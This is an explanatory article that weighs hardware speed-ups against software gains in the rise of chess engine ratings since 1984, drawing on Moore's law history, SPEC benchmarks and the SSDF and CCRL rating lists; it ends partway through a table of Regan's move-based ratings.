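# Has chess engine strength followed Moore's law? The 18-month and two-year doubling times, and the part played by software

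## What does it mean for chess strength to follow Moore's law?

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. People quote the interval as 18 months or two years, and they often extend the law to computer speed. Chess engines, the programs that play chess, have improved for decades on increasingly fast computers, and many writers conclude that chess strength "follows Moore's law".

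A blog post from CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives a typical version of the claim. It describes the chess ratings of computers as "remarkably linear over more than 30 years", while computing power doubled every 18 months. The post also briefly mentions that the algorithms improved exponentially over the same period, which means that better software was raising the ratings as well as faster hardware.

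Chess ratings cannot follow the same curve as computing power, because ratings grow by addition and computing power grows by multiplication. Making sense of the claim that chess strength follows Moore's law therefore requires some knowledge of what an engine does with a faster computer and what a rating measures.

### How an engine chooses a move

A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves. An engine tries each move, then each reply to it, and so on, producing a tree of positions. A move by one side is called a ply, and each position in the search is called a node. The tree is far too large to follow to the end of the game, so the engine stops at some depth and evaluates the positions it has reached.

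The evaluation is a single number. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the usual unit as the centipawn, a hundredth of the value of a pawn. A knight or bishop counts for 300 to 350, a rook for about 500 and a queen for 850 to 1,000, with adjustments for such things as the safety of the king and the freedom of the pieces. (Many newer engines get the number from a small neural network.)

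The engine then works backwards from the ends of the lines. On its own turns it takes the highest value, and on the opponent's turns it takes the lowest, since the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the engine. For example, it chooses a move that leads to a position worth +30 against the best reply over a move that wins a rook if the opponent blunders but loses a pawn if the opponent answers correctly.

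Nearly all engines search one ply deep, then two, then three, until the time for the move runs out, so a faster computer searches deeper in the same time. An engine's speed on a given machine is usually measured in nodes per second. Pohl (2026), who runs engine tests on two notebook computers, reports about 500,000 nodes per second for Stockfish 19, a leading free engine, on a single processor thread.

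Even at that speed, an engine that examined every move could not search far ahead. With 35 moves in each position, there are about 1.5 million positions four plies ahead, which would take three seconds to search at Pohl's speed. Six plies ahead there are 1.8 billion, which would take an hour. Engines search deeper by skipping lines that cannot change the decision, or that probably won't. The effective branching factor is the factor by which the number of nodes grows with each extra ply. Regan puts it at about 6 when an engine skips only the lines that provably don't matter, and under 2 with riskier shortcuts.

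Each further ply multiplies the work by the branching factor, *b*, so a computer that is *k* times faster searches log *k* / log *b* plies deeper. Doubling the speed adds about 0.4 of a ply if the branching factor is 6, and a whole ply if it is 2. Speed that keeps doubling on schedule therefore adds depth in equal steps. If each step is also worth the same number of rating points, the rating rises in a straight line. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a survey of how fast algorithms improve, uses the same rule of thumb, that repeated doublings of speed raise the rating linearly. Whether each step in depth is worth the same number of points is an empirical question, and the arithmetic of search trees doesn't guarantee it.

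### What a rating measures

Chess ratings use a system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed around 1960. It predicts the score between two players from the difference between their ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

*The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) gives this as the American federation's standard formula. After an event, the federation compares a player's actual score with the expected score and raises or lowers the rating in proportion to the difference.

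| Rating gap *d* | 10^(−d/400) | Expected score of the stronger side | Ratio of the two sides' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.750 | 57.1% | 1.33 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 76.0% | 3.16 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |

An expected score is not a winning probability. An engine that wins 52% of its games and draws the rest also scores 76%.

The 400 in the Elo formula is a convention. According to University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a set of course notes, the American federation already used 200 points as the width of one class of player. Elo wanted a one-class gap to mean a score of about 75%, and using 400, twice that width, in the formula comes close enough. Real games do not fit the formula perfectly, especially at wide gaps. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports 836 games between human players exactly 400 points apart, in which the stronger side scored 88.2%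 instead of the expected 91%.

The formula uses only the rating difference *d*, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, classes his ratings as an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, rather than a ratio scale, like weight. A 2,800 player is not twice as strong as a 1,400 player. With 1,000 points added, the same two players would be rated 3,800 and 2,400, and the ratio would no longer be two.

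Current engine ratings also show that a rating is informative only when compared with another on the same list. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports results from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a group of testers who play engines against each other, for two chess variants with shuffled starting positions. Stockfish 18 has 4,093 points on one list and 3,829 on the other, while an older engine, Dragon 3.3, has 3,998 and 3,734. Both engines' ratings are 264 points lower on the second list, yet Stockfish leads by 95 on both. The exact match is partly luck, as the lead for other pairs of engines differs by ten points or so between the lists.

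So "chess strength doubles every 18 months" has no direct meaning. Someone could choose to define strength as the ratio in the last column of the table, which doubles with every 120 points. But there's no reason why engines should take as long to gain 120 points as the number of transistors takes to double.

We can test whether ratings rise linearly while computing speed rises exponentially. Even a perfectly straight line would not establish the cause, because programmers who added the same number of points every year would produce one on a computer that never changed. The line also cannot continue forever. Regan points out that today's best engines could perhaps draw some share of games against any opponent. If that share were 20%, a perfect player would score at most 90% against them, and its rating could be at most about 380 points above theirs.

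### From a doubling time to points per year

To find out how much of the rise came from hardware, we need to convert a doubling time into rating points. Let *T* be the time in years in which computing speed doubles, and let *e* be the number of points an engine gains from one doubling. Over *t* years speed doubles *t/T* times. Each doubling is worth *e* points, so the gain is *e × t/T*. Divide by *t*:

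**points per year from hardware = points per doubling ÷ doubling time in years.**

If each doubling adds a round 50 points, hardware adds 50 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 33 points a year with an 18-month doubling time and 50 ÷ 2 = 25 with a two-year one. The shorter doubling time makes the hardware contribution a third larger, however many points a doubling adds.

The choice of doubling time has a large effect on how much of the improvement is attributed to software. Suppose, again for illustration, that the best engines gained 50 points a year in total. Hardware would account for two thirds of that on the 18-month figure and half on the two-year figure, and better programs would account for the other 17 or 25 points a year. For hardware to explain all 50 points, a doubling would have to be worth 75 points if it took 18 months, or 100 if it took two years.

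The difference between the two doubling times is small over a year or two, but it compounds. Over 30 years, a computer that doubles in speed every 18 months becomes about a million times faster (20 doublings), while one that doubles every two years becomes about 33,000 times faster (15 doublings).

The identity is arithmetic, but applying it to real history requires some assumptions. One is that a doubling adds about the same number of points at every level of play. Another is that *T* describes the speed at which computers run chess programs, for which a transistor count is at best a stand-in. Finally, subtracting the hardware points from the total and attributing the rest to software, as Grace does, assumes that the two contributions are separate. They may not be if some programming ideas only help on fast machines.

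### Two kinds of rating list

Most of the evidence comes from rating lists, which rank engines by ratings that testers compute from games between them. More games give a narrower margin of error. On one of the lists that Banks reports, Stockfish 18 has a margin of 9 points either way after 5,897 games, while an engine with 463 games has a margin of 21. Regan notes that games between computers do not connect to the human rating pool, so an engine's 3,600 and a world champion's 2,850 are not really on the same scale.

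The computer the testers use matters most for the question of hardware. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, SSDF, has published a rating list since 1984 and has moved to newer machines several times. Its engines play at a slow tournament pace, with two hours for the first 40 moves. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) gives an eight-core AMD Ryzen 7 1800X as the latest machine. Each entry on the list is a program paired with a computer, so the same program can appear twice. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), the engine Arasan 23.4 has 3,524 points on the Ryzen and 3,439 on an older machine, the Q6600. The 85-point gap is imprecise because Arasan had played only 160 games on the Ryzen.

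CCRL tries to control for differences in hardware by adjusting the time limit on each tester's computer, so that an engine searches a comparable number of nodes wherever it plays. Under the current rules, an engine gets the equivalent of 40 moves in 15 minutes on a reference processor, an Intel i7-4770K. Each tester times a benchmark program on their own machine and scales the limit to match. CCRL gives a worked example from its earlier rules, when the reference was an older AMD processor and the limit was 40 minutes. The reference machine finished the benchmark in 48 seconds, so a tester whose computer needed 55 seconds would allow 40 × 55 ÷ 48, or about 46 minutes.

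The adjustment can be large. In the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, Graham Banks of CCRL mentions a fast Intel machine that plays 40 moves in 15 minutes and an old Q6600 that gets 32 minutes for the same number. He also says the old 40-minute limit is equivalent to around 18 minutes on modern hardware, which suggests that the later switch to 15 minutes on a newer reference processor left the computation per move roughly unchanged.

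Even ratings on "fixed hardware" can partly reflect hardware. The benchmark runs on one processor core, but CCRL ratings include any advantage an engine gains from using several, so a fair comparison over the years has to use entries with the same number of cores. A program that makes unusually good use of a new chip's instructions may also gain an advantage that the benchmark doesn't measure. The two groups differ in more than hardware, since CCRL switches off an engine's own library of prepared openings, while SSDF often tests an engine with it.

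Ratings from 2008 show why both kinds of list are useful. SSDF moved to a computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. At about the same time, a much stronger engine, Deep Rybka 3, took first place on its list. SSDF's top rating jumped, but it was impossible to tell from that list alone how much of the jump came from the engine. CCRL's top rating also jumped, although its hardware had not changed. Grace observes that the SSDF jump was larger than those on other lists by roughly 120 points, which is what the average program had gained.

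A long chart of the best rating each year usually combines the effects of better programs and better machines. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024), which covers 1985 to 2023, does this because it draws largely on SSDF. How much of the rise came from faster computers, and how much from better software? Does a doubling time of 18 months or two years fit the record better?

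## Does computing power double every 18 months or every two years?

People call both figures "Moore's law", but they began as predictions about different quantities. Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every two years. Most accounts credit the 18-month figure to David House, Moore's colleague at Intel, who was predicting how fast computers would run. The processors that chess programs ran on doubled in speed about every 20 months in the 1990s, but have taken far longer than two years since.

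### Where the two figures come from

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) is about cost. Putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper, until so many chips came out defective that the cost per component rose again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year, and he extrapolated the trend to 65,000 components by 1975. He mentions speed only in passing, noting that smaller structures can run faster for the same power per unit of area.

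Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth into its causes to see whether it could continue. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines had packed 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these gave a factor of 640, and Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less of the chip's surface on isolation and wiring. Designers had nearly run out of surface to reclaim, and he expected at most another factor of four from that source. He therefore predicted that by the end of the 1970s the count would double about every two years instead of every year. The two-year figure was approximate, as larger chips and finer lines alone had been doubling the count every 1.7 years.

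House's figure is known from later accounts. *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003) reports on a speech in which Moore tried to clear up the history. House had noted that changes in transistor counts would cause computer performance to double every 18 months. "House said 18 months, not me," Moore said. He had made the same complaint in *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview in Scientific American. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* dates House's version to around 1975.

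Performance could double faster than the transistor count because each new generation of chips had smaller transistors, which also switch faster. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2017), an economist's study of chip prices and performance, gives the engineering rule that making a transistor 30% shorter halves its area and can raise the processor's clock rate (the number of steps it takes each second) by about 40%.

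Flamm points to a second origin for the 18-month figure, this one based on component counts. From the mid-1970s, memory makers released a new generation of chips about every three years. Each generation stored four times as much as the last, which is equivalent to doubling every 18 months. Someone who quotes 18 months for the number of components on a chip may therefore be repeating a real trend in memory chips, but that trend does not determine how fast a processor searches chess positions.

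Sources have since confused transistor counts with computing power. A lecture slide titled *Growth of Microprocessor Performance* plots processor speed, but its caption gives 1.5 years as the doubling time for transistors per chip. MIT News' *Q&A* with the researcher Neil Thompson gives "every year or two" for transistors and about two years for computing power, in consecutive sentences. CITP attributes to Moore the claim that computing power doubled every 18 months, which is House's figure. In *Moore's Law*, a forum discussion that mjlef started about the trend's end, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess engine Crafty, objected that the law concerns the number of transistors in a given area, "which is NOT the same as doubling the speed".

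### How far apart the two figures are

Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows by 59% a year, compared with 41% if it doubles every two years. Over six years, the shorter doubling time gives four doublings instead of three.

| Years | Speed-up, 18-month doubling | Speed-up, two-year doubling | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 (4 doublings) | 8 (3 doublings) | 2 |
| 15 | about 1,000 (10 doublings) | about 180 (7.5 doublings) | 5.7 |
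| 30 | about 1 million (20 doublings) | about 33,000 (15 doublings) | 32 |

Over 30 years, an 18-month doubling time gives five more doublings than a two-year one, a 32-fold difference in computing power. If each doubling adds about 50 rating points, using the 18-month figure would attribute about 250 more points to hardware and 250 fewer to software.

All of this assumes that computers kept to one rate for the whole period, and they didn't.

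### How fast a single processor became

The longest measured series comes from *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the opening chapter of a standard textbook on computer architecture. It runs from 1978 to the early 2020s and uses the "integer" tests from SPEC, a set of test programs that manufacturers run on their machines. These tests suit chess better than SPEC's scientific calculations because traditional engines work mostly with whole numbers. The doubling times below are derived from the textbook's growth rates.

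| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years (20 months) |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| 2015 to about 2022 | 9% | 8.0 years |

Even here the two famous figures get in the way. The textbook describes the growth of 1986–2003 as a doubling every two years in the caption to its chart and as a doubling every 1.5 years in the main text. At 52% a year the answer is 20 months, which lies between them. Kanellos also gives 20 months as the actual pace in 2003. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), a programmer's analysis of about 5,000 SPEC results, finds a 28-fold gain between 1996 and 2004, and that works out to 20 months as well. (The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because the textbook and the programmer both drew on SPEC.)

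Flamm's figures for Intel desktop processors show that integer performance grew by about 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, which is a doubling every 18 months, as House predicted. From the end of 2000 through 2004, growth fell to about 33% a year, or a doubling every 2.4 years. So the 18-month figure was right for processor speed for a short period, two decades after House is supposed to have made the prediction.

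The sources differ on how much growth slowed. Flamm finds growth of 17% a year from 2005 to 2016, a doubling every 4.4 years, with hardly any further decline after 2012. The textbook has growth dropping to 12% and then 9%. Flamm follows one company's desktop chips while the textbook follows a selection of fast machines, so the two need not match exactly. The textbook's later figures are also hard to interpret as the speed of one processor, because since 2007 the fastest results have come from compilers that automatically spread parts of a program over several processors. *A Look Back* excludes the tests that gain most from this and finds growth of 21% a year between 2004 and 2012, a doubling every 3.6 years, based on a trend line the programmer drew by eye. All of these estimates put the doubling time after 2004 well above two years.

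### Why clock rates stopped rising

Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, observed in 1974 that smaller transistors needed less power, in proportion to their area. For about three decades, manufacturers could therefore fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster without making a given area of the chip hotter. This worked only as long as the voltage kept falling, and around 2004 manufacturers could not lower it further without making the circuits unreliable. After that, a faster clock meant a hotter chip. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives power as the main reason that clock rates stalled.

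Intel cancelled its next single-core design in May 2004 and turned to chips with several cores, each of which is a complete processor. Individual cores kept improving because designers found ways to get more work out of each clock cycle. *A Look Back* lists a 3.2-gigahertz Pentium 4 from February 2004 and a 2.9-gigahertz Pentium G850 from June 2011. The G850 scored almost four times as high on the single-processor test, despite its slower clock. If performance had doubled every 18 months, it would have scored about 30 times as high.

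Transistor counts held to Moore's two-year schedule for about another decade, and much of the increase went into extra cores. Extra cores show most clearly that transistor counts can grow without a matching gain in speed. A chip with twice as many cores has roughly twice the transistors, but a program written for one core runs no faster on it.

### Why a chess engine gains less from extra cores

A program has to divide its work to use several cores, and some work does not divide. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a fraction *s* of the work has to run on one core, then *N* cores speed the program up by

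1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

If a tenth of a program's work is not divided among the cores, eight cores run it 4.7 times as fast as one core, and no number of cores can run it more than ten times as fast.

A further difficulty in chess is that two cores may examine twice as many nodes per second without reaching a given depth in half the time. An engine uses the lines it has already searched to work out which others it can safely skip. Suppose it has searched one move fully and found it to be worth +30. When it turns to the next move, it can stop as soon as it finds a reply that holds that move below +30. A second core that starts on the next move straight away doesn't have the +30 yet, so it examines positions that a single core would have skipped. The Chessprogramming wiki therefore distinguishes "scaling", the change in search speed, from "speedup", the change in the time it takes to complete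 a search.

Programmers have long used rules of thumb for the loss. michiguel, in *SMP speed up*, a forum thread, quotes the one for Crafty:

speed-up = 1 + 0.7 × (number of processors − 1).

By this rule, four processors are equivalent to 3.1 single processors, and eight are equivalent to 5.9. Hyatt, who often cites the rule, describes it as a rough estimate that could be off by 2 or 3 with 16 processors. The rule is linear, which michiguel takes as a hint that Amdahl's law is not the main cause of the loss, since under that law each extra processor would add less than the one before.

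Regan (2014), in *The New Chess World Champion*, puts the gain at "only about 60–65% from each doubling of cores". He could mean that twice the cores make an engine 1.6 to 1.65 times faster, or that they bring 60–65% of the benefit of doubling the speed. Either way, doubling the cores is worth 0.6 to 0.7 of a doubling in speed.

More recent engines make better use of extra cores. Stockfish uses Lazy SMP, a method in which all the cores search the same position at once and share a table of what they have found. In the forum thread *Stockfish 8*, a member called Laskos worked out the benefit from games between a copy of the engine with a second thread and a copy with twice the time. The copy with twice the time was only 6 points stronger, with a margin of error of 5 points, and doubling the time was worth about 90 points. The second thread therefore made the engine about 1.91 times faster,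 compared with 1.7 times for engines from a few years earlier.

The loss grows with more threads but remains modest. A test quoted in *SMP SF Formula* gave Stockfish eight threads in one match and eight times the thinking time in another, each against the ordinary version. The threads gained 179 rating points in 1,000 games and the extra time gained 218, so the threads provided 82% of the gain from extra time. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023) gives 83% for eight threads. If every doubling of speed adds the same number of points, 82% of three doublings is 2.46 doublings, which makes eight cores equivalent to one core running about 5.5 times as fast.

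These gains are hard to credit to hardware or software alone. Someone who owned an eight-core machine in 2010 already had the cores, but a better way of dividing the search among them made the engine stronger on the same machine.

### Which doubling time fits which period

The two-year figure describes transistor counts from the late 1970s until some time after 2010. In July 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that doubling now took closer to two and a half years (Fortune, 2015). Flamm dates the end of the two-year cycle in manufacturing to 2014. The textbook estimates that a leading processor would have had about 106 billion transistors in 2022 if the old pace had continued, and compares this with 20 billion on Apple's M2. The M2 is a laptop chip and larger ones exist, so the true shortfall is probably less than fivefold. Fortune (2024) also concludes that the count no longer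 doubles every two years.

For the speed of a single processor, a doubling time of 18 months is right for the late 1990s and slightly too short for 1986–2003 as a whole. Two years is too long for 1986–2003 and much too short for every period since. But two years is about the average between 1984, when SSDF's list begins, and 2011, because the textbook's rates add up to about 13.3 doublings over those 27 years. Speed did not double every two years during any long stretch of that period. From 1984 to 2022, the average is one doubling every 2.6 years.

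Extra cores narrow the gap after 2003 but don't close it. The textbook's rates multiply to a 15-fold gain from 2003 to 2022. If the newer machine has eight cores and uses them as efficiently as Stockfish does, the gain is roughly 80-fold, or a doubling every three years. A two-year doubling would have given a factor of about 700, and an 18-month doubling about 6,500. The gain could be greater with a much larger machine, or with an engine such as Leela Chess Zero, which does its calculations on a graphics card. In the forum thread *Chess AI engine in 5 years*, Dann Corbit cites the power of such cards to support his claim that computers double in strength every year. But most engines run on ordinary processors, and the power of graphics cards doesn't show how fast those processors have improved.

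Careful writers still apply the two-year figure to speed in years when it doesn't hold. Regan uses it to count nine doublings in the 18 years after the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A single processor's speed doubled about six and a half times in that period at the textbook's rates. Using four cores at Regan's own figure of 60–65% efficiency would bring the total to about eight.

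The break around 2003 also makes the hardware explanation of chess progress easier to test. The time a single processor took to double in speed rose from 20 months to more than three years. If faster processors had been the only thing raising engines' ratings, and each doubling had kept adding the same number of points, engines would have gained about half as many points per year after the break as before it.

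## How fast have chess programs gained strength?

The top engine on SSDF's list had 1,631 points at the end of 1984 and 3,586 at the end of 2023, an average gain of 50 points a year. The leader gained 61 points a year up to 2003 and 40 a year after that. Engines improved more slowly once processor speed stopped growing at its old rate, but the pace fell by only about a third, when it would have been expected to halve if processor speed had been the only cause. The size of the fall depends on the starting year. The leader gained 196 points in 1985 alone. Without that year, the average up to 2003 is 54 points a year, and the later pace is only a quarter lower.

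### Estimates for the years before 1984

Grace cites the longest but least reliable series, a chart that L. Stephen Coles drew in 1994 for an article on the history of computer chess. Coles calculated from it that the best programs had gained roughly 40 points a year since 1960.

Nobody seems to know where the early ratings came from. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI progress, found no sources for Coles's chart or for a similar one by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The charts also begin differently, Coles's with a machine above 1,000 points in about 1950 and Moravec's with one at about 800 in 1957. The first complete chess program dates from around 1957, so Coles's chart may include a rating from before any computer could play a whole game.

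If we accept Moravec's rating of 800 points for the 1957 program, the rise to the 2,902 points of SSDF's 2006 leader works out to 43 points a year. That is close to Coles's figure but doesn't strongly confirm it, because a starting rating of 400 would make the gain 51 points a year.

### The Swedish list from 1984

SSDF's list is much better evidence because it is based on actual games. Grace finds that the ratings of the list's year-end leaders rose fairly smoothly, by 50 points a year, from 1985 to 2007. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* extends the same series to 2018, assumes a linear trend, and finds no single jump equal to ten or more years of progress. The two studies do not confirm each other, because both took their numbers from the same secondhand table, which AI Impacts says it did not verify.

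At least in its early years, the SSDF series leaves out the strongest chess computers, which were in research laboratories. Its first leader, the Novag Super Constellation, was a home chess computer with a 4-megahertz processor. According to Regan, in 1988 Hans Berliner's HiTech became the first machine recognised as surpassing 2,400, while SSDF's leader was rated 1,993. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, was rated 2,552 at about the end of the 1980s, a number SSDF's leader did not pass until 1999. The two scales may not match exactly, but that can't explain a gap of 500 points.

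Grace reproduces a chart that Luke Muehlhauser compiled in 2011 by joining Moravec's ratings for research machines to SSDF's ratings for later programs. Around 2000, the chart switches from Deep Blue, which had hundreds of specialised chess chips, to programs on ordinary desktop computers. The hardware behind the top rating became slower at that point, so no doubling time for processors can describe the whole chart. SSDF's own series avoids this problem because it includes only machines that ordinary people could own.

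SSDF's hardware improved in jumps, because the association kept a test machine for years and then replaced it with a much faster one. From 2001, the year-end leaders fall into three long stretches, each on a single computer.

| Machine | Years | Leader's rating, first and last year | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlon, 1.2 GHz, one core | 2001–2007 | 2,709 to 2,935 | 38 |
| Q6600, 2.4 GHz, four cores | 2008–2016 | 3,238 to 3,366 | 16 |
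| Ryzen 7 1800X, 3.6 GHz, eight cores | 2017–2021 | 3,406 to 3,578 | 43 |

The gains within each row came from better programs, including programs that made better use of several cores, or from drift in the ratings, and cannot be explained by faster computers.

CITP's phrase "remarkably linear" therefore somewhat overstates how steady the rise was. A straight line from SSDF's leader in 1984 to its leader in 2017 rises 54 points a year and passes 316 points below the leader of 2008 and 50 below the leader of 2013. The rise looks straight on a chart that covers almost 1,800 points, but the slope over five years varies widely depending on the years chosen, and can be zero.

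### The jump of 2008

Rybka 2.3.1 led the SSDF rating list at the end of 2007 with 2,935 points. Deep Rybka 3 took the lead in September 2008 with 3,238. The gain of 303 points is by far the largest in the series, and AI Impacts counts it as four years of progress in one jump.

SSDF moved from the Athlon to the Q6600 at the same time as the new engine arrived. The new machine also had a 64-bit operating system, which lets a program handle all 64 squares of a chessboard in a single number. The average program gained 120 points, which is a rough estimate of the machine's contribution. Subtracting this from the 303-point gain leaves 183 points for the improvement in Rybka.

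Grace also tried to divide the 120 points among the features of the new machine. She estimated the value of extra cores and of 64-bit software from the ratings of different Rybka versions on CCRL:

- Each doubling of the number of cores added 30 to 60 points. Going from one core to four is two doublings, worth 60 to 120.
- Moving from 32-bit to 64-bit software added about 30.
- That leaves between 0 and 30 points for doubling the processor speed.

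The last figure, for speed, looks too low. It is at most half of the 60 points that chess forum folklore gives for a doubling of speed, although Grace calls her results close to the folk estimates. Her figure for cores is fairly close to the folk estimate of 40 points per doubling. At the top of her range for cores, the two changes other than speed add up to 150 points, more than the whole gain.

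One likely reason is that she assumed the average program gained as much from extra cores as Rybka did. If SSDF's average included several programs that could use only one core, the extra cores contributed less than she assumed and the faster processor contributed more. The clock rate also probably understates how much faster each core was. The total of 120 points is more reliable than the estimates for its parts.

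The 183-point figure for Rybka has a similar weakness. Deep Rybka 3 could use all four cores, so it probably gained more from the new machine than the average program did, and some of the 183 points may be due to hardware. But better software clearly accounts for much of the jump, because the top rating also rose sharply on CCRL and on a third list, the Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT), with no change of hardware on either.

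After 2008, ratings almost stopped rising. The top rating on the SSDF list rose three points in five years, and Grace, writing in 2013, saw no progress on the lists since Rybka 3. On CCRL, two new versions of Rybka, in 2006 and 2008, produced large jumps, while twelve other changes of leader barely raised the top rating. The best engine on CCRL in 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best of 2006 with the same number of cores. That gain from software averages about 37 points a year over the seven years, but nearly all of it came in one jump.

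The best program available may also have been stronger than SSDF's leader. Grace names Houdini as the top-rated program of 2013, but Houdini never appears among SSDF's year-end leaders.

### Progress since 2013

The pause ended soon after Grace's report. The top rating on the SSDF list rose from 3,241 points in 2013 to 3,573 in 2020, an average of 47 a year. It gained only 13 points in the next three years. From 2013 to 2023, the average gain was 34.5 points a year.

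By 2022, only a few points separated the top engines on the SSDF list. In *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022), Stockfish 13 leads with 3,578 points, five more than the previous leader, Leela Chess Zero (Lc0). A year later, *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2022-12-31* (Sandin, 2022) gives Lc0 3,575 points and two versions of Stockfish 3,574 each. SSDF's last list, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), gives 3,586 points to Lc0 and 3,582 to Stockfish 16. Stockfish had played just 200 games, and its rating has a margin of error of about 50 points either way. The two engines also ran on different hardware, since Lc0 used a graphics card.

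SSDF's record ends there, but other testers have continued. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions of Stockfish at short, long and very long time limits. The annual gains below are calculated from its ratings and release dates.

| Time limit | Stockfish 9, February 2018 | Stockfish 12, September 2020 | Stockfish 18, January 2026 | Points per year, 2018–2020 | Points per year, 2020–2026 |
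|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3,083 | 3,326 | 3,553 | 94 | 42 |
| Long | 3,289 | 3,488 | 3,627 | 77 | 26 |
| Very long | 3,397 | 3,530 | 3,665 | 51 | 25 |

Stockfish has kept improving since 2020, though at about half its earlier pace or less. The earlier period looks unusually fast because it includes Stockfish 12, which introduced a neural network for evaluating positions. Over all eight years, Stockfish gained 59 points a year at the short time limit but only 34 at the very long one. The very long limit is probably the fairer comparison with SSDF, whose games were slow. The rate at that limit almost exactly matches SSDF's average for 2013–2023, though partly by luck, because the periods differ.

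The latest leader found on a CCRL list for ordinary chess is Stockfish 17.1, which CCRL (2026) rates at 3,792 points, with a margin of 10, on the Blitz list of 16 May, using eight cores. The best comparable engine of 2013 was rated about 3,148 on CCRL's slower list, by Grace's figures. The two ratings aren't directly comparable, because the newer entry had more cores and the lists use different time limits. The difference between them works out to 50 points a year, but it is not a reliable measure of progress.

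### Why ratings from different decades are hard to compare

Testers sometimes change how they calculate ratings. At the start of 2012, all the top engines on CEGT lost around 200 points at once. The programs had not become weaker, so Grace concludes that CEGT had adjusted its method. Graham Banks of CCRL told her that some late jumps on his list most likely also came from experiments with the ratings. SSDF calibrated its ratings in 2000 using games against humans. If testers shift every rating on a list, including past ones, the slope stays the same, but a chart that joins old ratings to new ones without correcting for the shift shows false progress or decline.

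An engine's rating can also drift when the rating method stays the same, because it depends on results against a changing set of opponents. Deep Rybka 3 fell from 3,238 to 3,227 between 2008 and 2010 on the same machine. Stockfish 12 led SSDF's list with 3,573 points at the end of 2020, but *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* implies a rating of 3,549 for it. On CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting position, Stockfish 18 was rated 4,103 in February (CCRL, 2026) and 4,093 in September (Banks), a difference within the margin of error.

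A chart of leaders tends to overstate engine strength, because when several engines are about equally strong, the one at the top has probably been lucky so far. Lc0 0.29.0 became the first program to pass 3,600 on SSDF's list, with 3,610 points after 297 games, but it had 3,586 after 600 games. If SSDF had stopped testing in May 2023, the record would show three times as much progress since 2020.

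The comparison between the 1980s and the present is also indirect. By the Elo formula, the Super Constellation would score about one point in 75,000 games against Stockfish 16. No tester could measure that gap by playing the two against each other, so the list compares them through games against programs of intermediate strength. If the formula were slightly but consistently wrong at each step, the error would add up over the 1,951 points between the two.

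The link between engine ratings and human ratings is weaker still. Regan counts only a few hundred games between humans and computers in notable matches under standard conditions over 40 years, and at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. A rating based on twelve games has a margin of error of roughly 150 to 200 points. AI Impacts says computers passed humans in 2006, when the top program on SSDF's list reached 2,902 points and the highest human rating until then was Kasparov's 2,851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov nine years earlier, when SSDF's top program had 2,418 points. Pohl gives his engine ratings a different name, "Celo", because he thinks engines this strong have no realistic human equivalents. He fixes Stockfish 19 at 3,905 points by definition.

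These problems matter much less over long periods than over short ones. An error of 100 points changes the slope of SSDF's 39-year record by under 3 points a year. Over a decade it changes the slope by 10 points a year, and over 2020–2023 it would be far larger than the entire gain. SSDF's list is therefore fairly reliable for the average gain of about 50 points a year since 1984, but not for the apparent standstill at its end.

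### Rating the moves instead of the results

Regan tried a method that does not depend on who played whom. He had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate essentially every legal move in the positions from a game, to a reported depth of 13, and compared the player's moves with those evaluations. A statistical model, which he had fitted to thousands of games between humans rated from 1600 to 2700, converts the number and size of the player's errors into what he calls an Intrinsic Performance Rating. The calculation leaves out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions in which one side is more than three pawns ahead.

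The method is useful because it rates games from any decade by the same standard, on a scale tied to human play. Regan applied it to major human-computer matches and computer championships from 1978 to 2015. Some of his results follow, with margins of two standard deviations.

| Year | Machine and event | Rating from its moves | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7, match with David Levy | 2,120 ± 490 | 159 |
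| 1983 | Belle, US Open | 2,180 ± 300 | 279 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought, Long Beach | 2,780 ± 230 | 269 |
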